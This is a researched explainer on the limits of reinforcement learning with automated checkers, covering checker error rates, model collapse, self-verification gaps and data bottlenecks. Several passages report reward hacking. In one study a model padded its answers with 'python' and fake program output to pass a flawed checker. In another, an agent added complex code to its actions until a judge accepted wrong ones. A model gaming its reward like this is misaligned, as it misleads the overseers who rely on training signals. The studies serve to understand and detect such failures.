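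After training, the model got about 90% of ordinary problems right, even with functions it had not seen, and used reasoning to find the answer in 85% of cases. On three harder sets, with longer strings or functions that change a string's length, it used reasoning less than half the time. In the other cases it guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy was 6% on the set with functions that change a string's length.

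The model had the strategy and had not cheated during training, but it had learned to use the strategy only in familiar conditions. Pang and Wang then mixed in problems with exactly one correct input, where step-by-step reasoning leads to a definite result. Although these problems looked less like the test, they nearly doubled the use of reasoning and greatly improved accuracy on the harder sets. As with the small models trained on varied combinations, a wider range of tasks helped more than extra training on one kind.

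### Why the findings differ

The findings conflict partly because studies draw different numbers of samples. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models as the number of samples grew, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead shrank. The test stopped at 16 samples, which may be too few to show that the larger models gained new abilities. In the invented example above, the trained model was also ahead at 16 samples, but the base model overtook it soon after 32.

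Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions also depends on how difficult the problems are. If the base model succeeds on a few per cent of attempts, reinforcement learning has plenty of successes to reinforce, but the result will look like sharpening because the base model can find the same solutions with more samples. Most standard benchmarks consist largely of such problems. In tests by Yue and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96% of MATH-500 within 256 samples, which left almost nothing for training to add. If the base model never succeeds, ordinary training adds nothing either. New solutions are most likely between these extremes, where easier problems, hints or partial credit help the model reach solutions that the base model would hardly ever have found.

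Longer training does not consistently expand or shrink coverage. Coverage shrank over 450 steps when Yue and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 2,000 problems, whereas ProRL reported expansion from much longer training. Yang found almost no correlation between the number of steps and reach across 16 models, but those models also differed in their data and methods. Further training on problems a model has already mastered probably narrows its coverage, while steps can build on each other if the model keeps getting new, slightly harder problems.

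The evidence that reach grows with model size is weak. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had higher reach on physics than any smaller model. Part of this difference came from the grading, because the program that checked answers rejected correct ones for their form more often when they came from larger models. Most of the 32-billion-parameter model's reach disappeared under a more lenient judge, and Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with size.

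### What small models can tell us about the largest training runs

Nearly all these comparisons use models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers can download both the base and trained versions and draw thousands of samples from each. The leading models of late 2026 may behave differently. A stronger base model has some chance of success on many more hard problems, so fewer of its groups of attempts fail completely. A solution that a small model would find once in a million attempts might appear once in a hundred attempts by a large model, which is often enough to learn from.

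Leading developers can also supply far more problems, and let models run programs and respond to the results over many turns. Most of the public experiments graded a model after a single attempt. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

AlphaProof shows that training scale and a steady supply of problems can matter more than model size. Its network is small, but training brought it to a level that earlier versions could not reach with extra search. This result is much closer to an expansion of coverage than any result in the studies of released models. AlphaProof also had a tree search and a checker for every step, so the result may not carry over to a model that writes whole answers.

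Greater scale could also leave reinforcement learning with less to add, because a better base model can already solve more problems. Outsiders can't measure this for the systems that solved open problems in 2026, since the developers haven't released the base models. Even the developers would need a lot of computation to make the comparison. OpenAI's average result in October took about three hours of computation, so 256 attempts of that length would take about 770 hours for each problem.

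## What limits training on self-found solutions

Training on self-found solutions depends on the checker that selects them. Suppose a share a of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of right answers in the new training data is then

share right = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

If 5% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, only about 34% of the new training data is right. If the checker accepts only 1% of the wrong answers, this rises to about 84%.

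The same checker produces much worse training data on harder problems. If only one answer in 1,000 is right and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, only 9% of the resulting training data is right. To get back to 84%, the checker could pass only about 0.02% of wrong answers. Checker errors therefore degrade the training data most on problems the model almost never solves, where a new solution would be most valuable.

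### How often checkers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average, and around half in general science. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, and most of these differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

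Language-model judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If only 5% of a model's answers were right, a judge with these error rates would accept a set of training answers of which only about 12% were right. Some judges accept a single colon as an answer.

Tests of computer programs can also be too lenient. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from a well-known set of software repairs, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. Lean checks every step of a proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. An audit of five sets of formal problems reported thousands of possible faults, including statements that were trivially true.

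### Random errors and exploitable ones

Reinforcement learning can tolerate many random errors. On average, a right answer earns t − f more reward than a wrong one, so training favours right answers as long as t − f is positive. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes t − f only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed.

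Consistent errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them, which researchers call reward hacking. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python", which the model already used in some answers. Those answers always passed, while others passed only if they were right, so training made the word more common. The model learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by made-up output. For the sum above, it answered −33.0534 instead of 79.637. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

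When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model started its answers with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, the model had little to learn from, just as when every attempt fails.

The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the results were worse. They suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

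Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied why some errors spread. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They kept the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 shared one, it ended at 16% on average, although the runs varied widely. Accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

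The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Accuracy therefore depends on which of the checker's errors developers fix. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

Models also exploit checker errors that nobody planted. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a set of tests for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the language-model judge accepted wrong actions. Adding a style check stopped this. But not every weak checker leads to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which lenient program tests inflated the reward during training without lowering accuracy on a stricter test.

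When the checker accepts wrong answers, developers may not notice, because the reward keeps rising while the model gets worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these errors. They propose auditing some answers separately and using the results to correct training.

### Model collapse

Even a perfect checker can't stop training data from losing variety. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) summarises the paper as showing that models trained purely on their own output lose diversity.

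Sampling alone can remove rare methods from the training data. Suppose 100 texts solve a problem, and only one of them uses a particular method. A model learns the frequencies exactly and writes 100 new texts, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model. The chance that none of the new texts uses the rare method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, later models can't learn the method from the data.

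We can measure variety as V, the chance that two texts picked at random, with replacement, use different methods. On average, each generation multiplies V by 1 − 1/100. V falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and below 1% after 500, even though every model learned its training data perfectly.

When a model writes more texts to train on, it loses methods more slowly on average, but the rarest methods are still not protected. A method that appears once in a million texts still has a 37% chance of being absent from the next million. This matters for new solutions, which are likely to be rare when a model first finds them.

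Keeping the original data largely prevents the loss. *Grounded Scaling* credits this result to Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who added synthetic data to real data instead of replacing it. In the example, suppose each model's 100 texts join the training set and nobody removes the old ones. When the set grows to k batches of 100, the average change in V is

V after = V before × (1 − 1/(100k²))

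Each new batch has less effect because the set has grown. The product of these factors for all k from 2 upwards is about 0.994, so V loses less than 1% on average no matter how many generations follow. The original text with the rare method also stays in the set.

Other theoretical work mostly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. These results can all be true, since a model may stop benefiting from more data without getting worse.

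Another remedy is to select synthetic data with a checker. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues, among others, for finding that a model can learn much more from synthetic data selected this way than from unchecked synthetic data. In some settings, training on the selected data even worked better than training on the full set of human-written data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a simple statistical model and finds that the benefit depends on how much synthetic data there is and on how strict and how biased the checker is.

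*Grounded Scaling* argues that over many rounds a checker moves the collapse instead of removing it, because the training data drift towards whatever the checker prefers. If ε measures how far the checker's preferences are from the truth and no reward exceeds C in size, then

true reward ≥ reward according to the checker − C × √(2ε)

With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, a model that scores 0.9 according to the checker has a true score of at least 0.7. Developers can estimate ε by testing the checker on difficult examples, so this limit is easier to monitor than a gradual loss of variety. But the checker can only choose among the answers the model still writes, so it can't restore a method the model no longer uses. Coverage can shrink in reinforcement learning for a similar reason.

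Most of this theory concerns simple statistical models, and few experiments test it at the scale of pretraining. The closest experiment is the synthetic pretraining in Yang's thesis on self-improving AI, which kept the real text and used one round of generation. Its success therefore fits the theory but doesn't show what would happen after many rounds.

### Judging better than one answers

Without an outside checker, a model can judge its own answers and train on the ones it prefers. This helps only if it judges better than it answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers a model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. In terms of the earlier formula,

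gap = a × (1 − a) × (t − f) / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, t − f and the gap are both zero. Suppose 40% of its answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Then 52% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 12 points. Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap by dividing the gap by the room for improvement. Here the room for improvement is 60 points, so the relative gap is about 19%.

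The gap was measured in seven families of models, with 128 answers per question. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had almost no positive gap, while medium and large models had one when they explained their judgements in a chain of thought. With that method, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

On other tasks there was often no gap. The table shows results for Qwen2 models on trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

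| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, yet only the largest models benefited. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models saw plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku. If so, it doesn't help that a task is easy to check in theory when the model hasn't learned to check it.

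For trivia, Song and colleagues reason that a model needs to have seen a fact both to state it and to recognise it. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models could recognise facts before they could state them. They taught the models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The gap tended to close as the models saw more examples. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. In either case, checking itself in this way can only help a model recover facts that were already in its training data.

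The gap also fell to almost zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the answers they had kept. It fell at a similar rate for models of all sizes. The models became more accurate with one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions.

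Larger experiments show the same danger. Some methods treat the most common answer in a group of the model's answers as correct and reward the model for giving it. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small sets of problems. But in a study with training sets of ordinary size, every reward that came from the model itself led to collapse within roughly 1,000 steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

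A little outside checking can prevent much of this. When researchers used Lean to check the most common answers, models averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 they reached when trained with the true answers. In another study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

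### Slow, costly or disputed feedback

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. In medicine and science, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets them. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave out something important.

In a medical study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge gave the model credit for more and more criteria during training, and the undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Better judging therefore didn't make up for a poor rubric. In creative writing, people disagree about the criteria, so it is harder to tell when a judge has made a mistake.

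Rewarding measured outcomes, as Alhajir and colleagues propose, would avoid such disputes but has the drawbacks described earlier.

Where experts can judge answers reliably, the problem is how long checking takes. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate checker on every tenth training step overcame most of the harm from errors that had made accuracy level off. With the "python" error, they had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step produces about 100,000 answers. If an expert needed an hour per answer, checking a tenth of them would take more than five working years, and checking half would take nearly 30.

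Slow feedback limits how fast a model can be trained this way, and money can't always speed it up. If each round of training has to wait a year for the results of a medical trial, ten rounds take ten years, however quickly the model learns.

Developers could avoid these costs if skills learned in mathematics and code carried over to other fields. The research organisation Forethought judges in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that what models learn from reinforcement learning still transfers only to a limited extent. Published experiments can't settle the question because they cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

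### Learning from fewer examples

The same essay argues that a shortage of data will slow AI progress but won't stop it from accelerating. Today's training methods might need millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. But Forethought expects that AI systems doing AI research will design learning algorithms that need no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain over 300 years of experience, which should be plenty for such an algorithm.

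In the essay, Forethought argues that an algorithm designed on virtual tasks could work in the real world, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, can learn both games. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, but people also use it to study physics.

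The sceptic then argues that a shortage of data would prevent AI research from speeding up at all. Forethought answers that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computation and less data. The sceptic objects that past progress relied on ever more experiments, which needed ever more computation and data. Forethought accepts this for computation, which it treats as a separate and possibly decisive limit, but says researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

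Forethought expects two problems with data. First, developers now improve training data partly by collecting the work of human experts, which will no longer work once models surpass those experts. Models would then have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking longer about each one. Second, new techniques lack the millions of tutorials and programs that models learned the old ones from. Adding a model's write-up of a technique it invented to the training data isn't enough, because current models learn poorly from a few documents. Someone has to generate a large and varied set of examples.

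Forethought thinks these problems make every stage of progress harder by about the same amount, so they don't prevent acceleration. If three successive advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes less time than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the total time more than doubled. It concedes that data shortages might significantly delay when AI can do AI research as well as people.

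This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled with each advance, the same three advances would take 12 months each and progress wouldn't accelerate. One reason to expect the handicap to grow somewhat is that as right answers become rarer, wrong ones make up a larger share of what an imperfect checker accepts. Exact checkers don't have this problem, and better models may also become better judges, as the relative gap in mathematics suggests.

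The proposed algorithm also doesn't exist yet. Forethought is unsure how much less data language models need now than they used to, and in Epoch AI's study the models had trouble inventing even a modest improvement in training. If AI systems find such an algorithm, feedback that is hard to collect would become much more practical to use, because experts could check a few hundred examples but not millions. The algorithm would not speed up a medical trial or settle what counts as a good answer when experts disagree.
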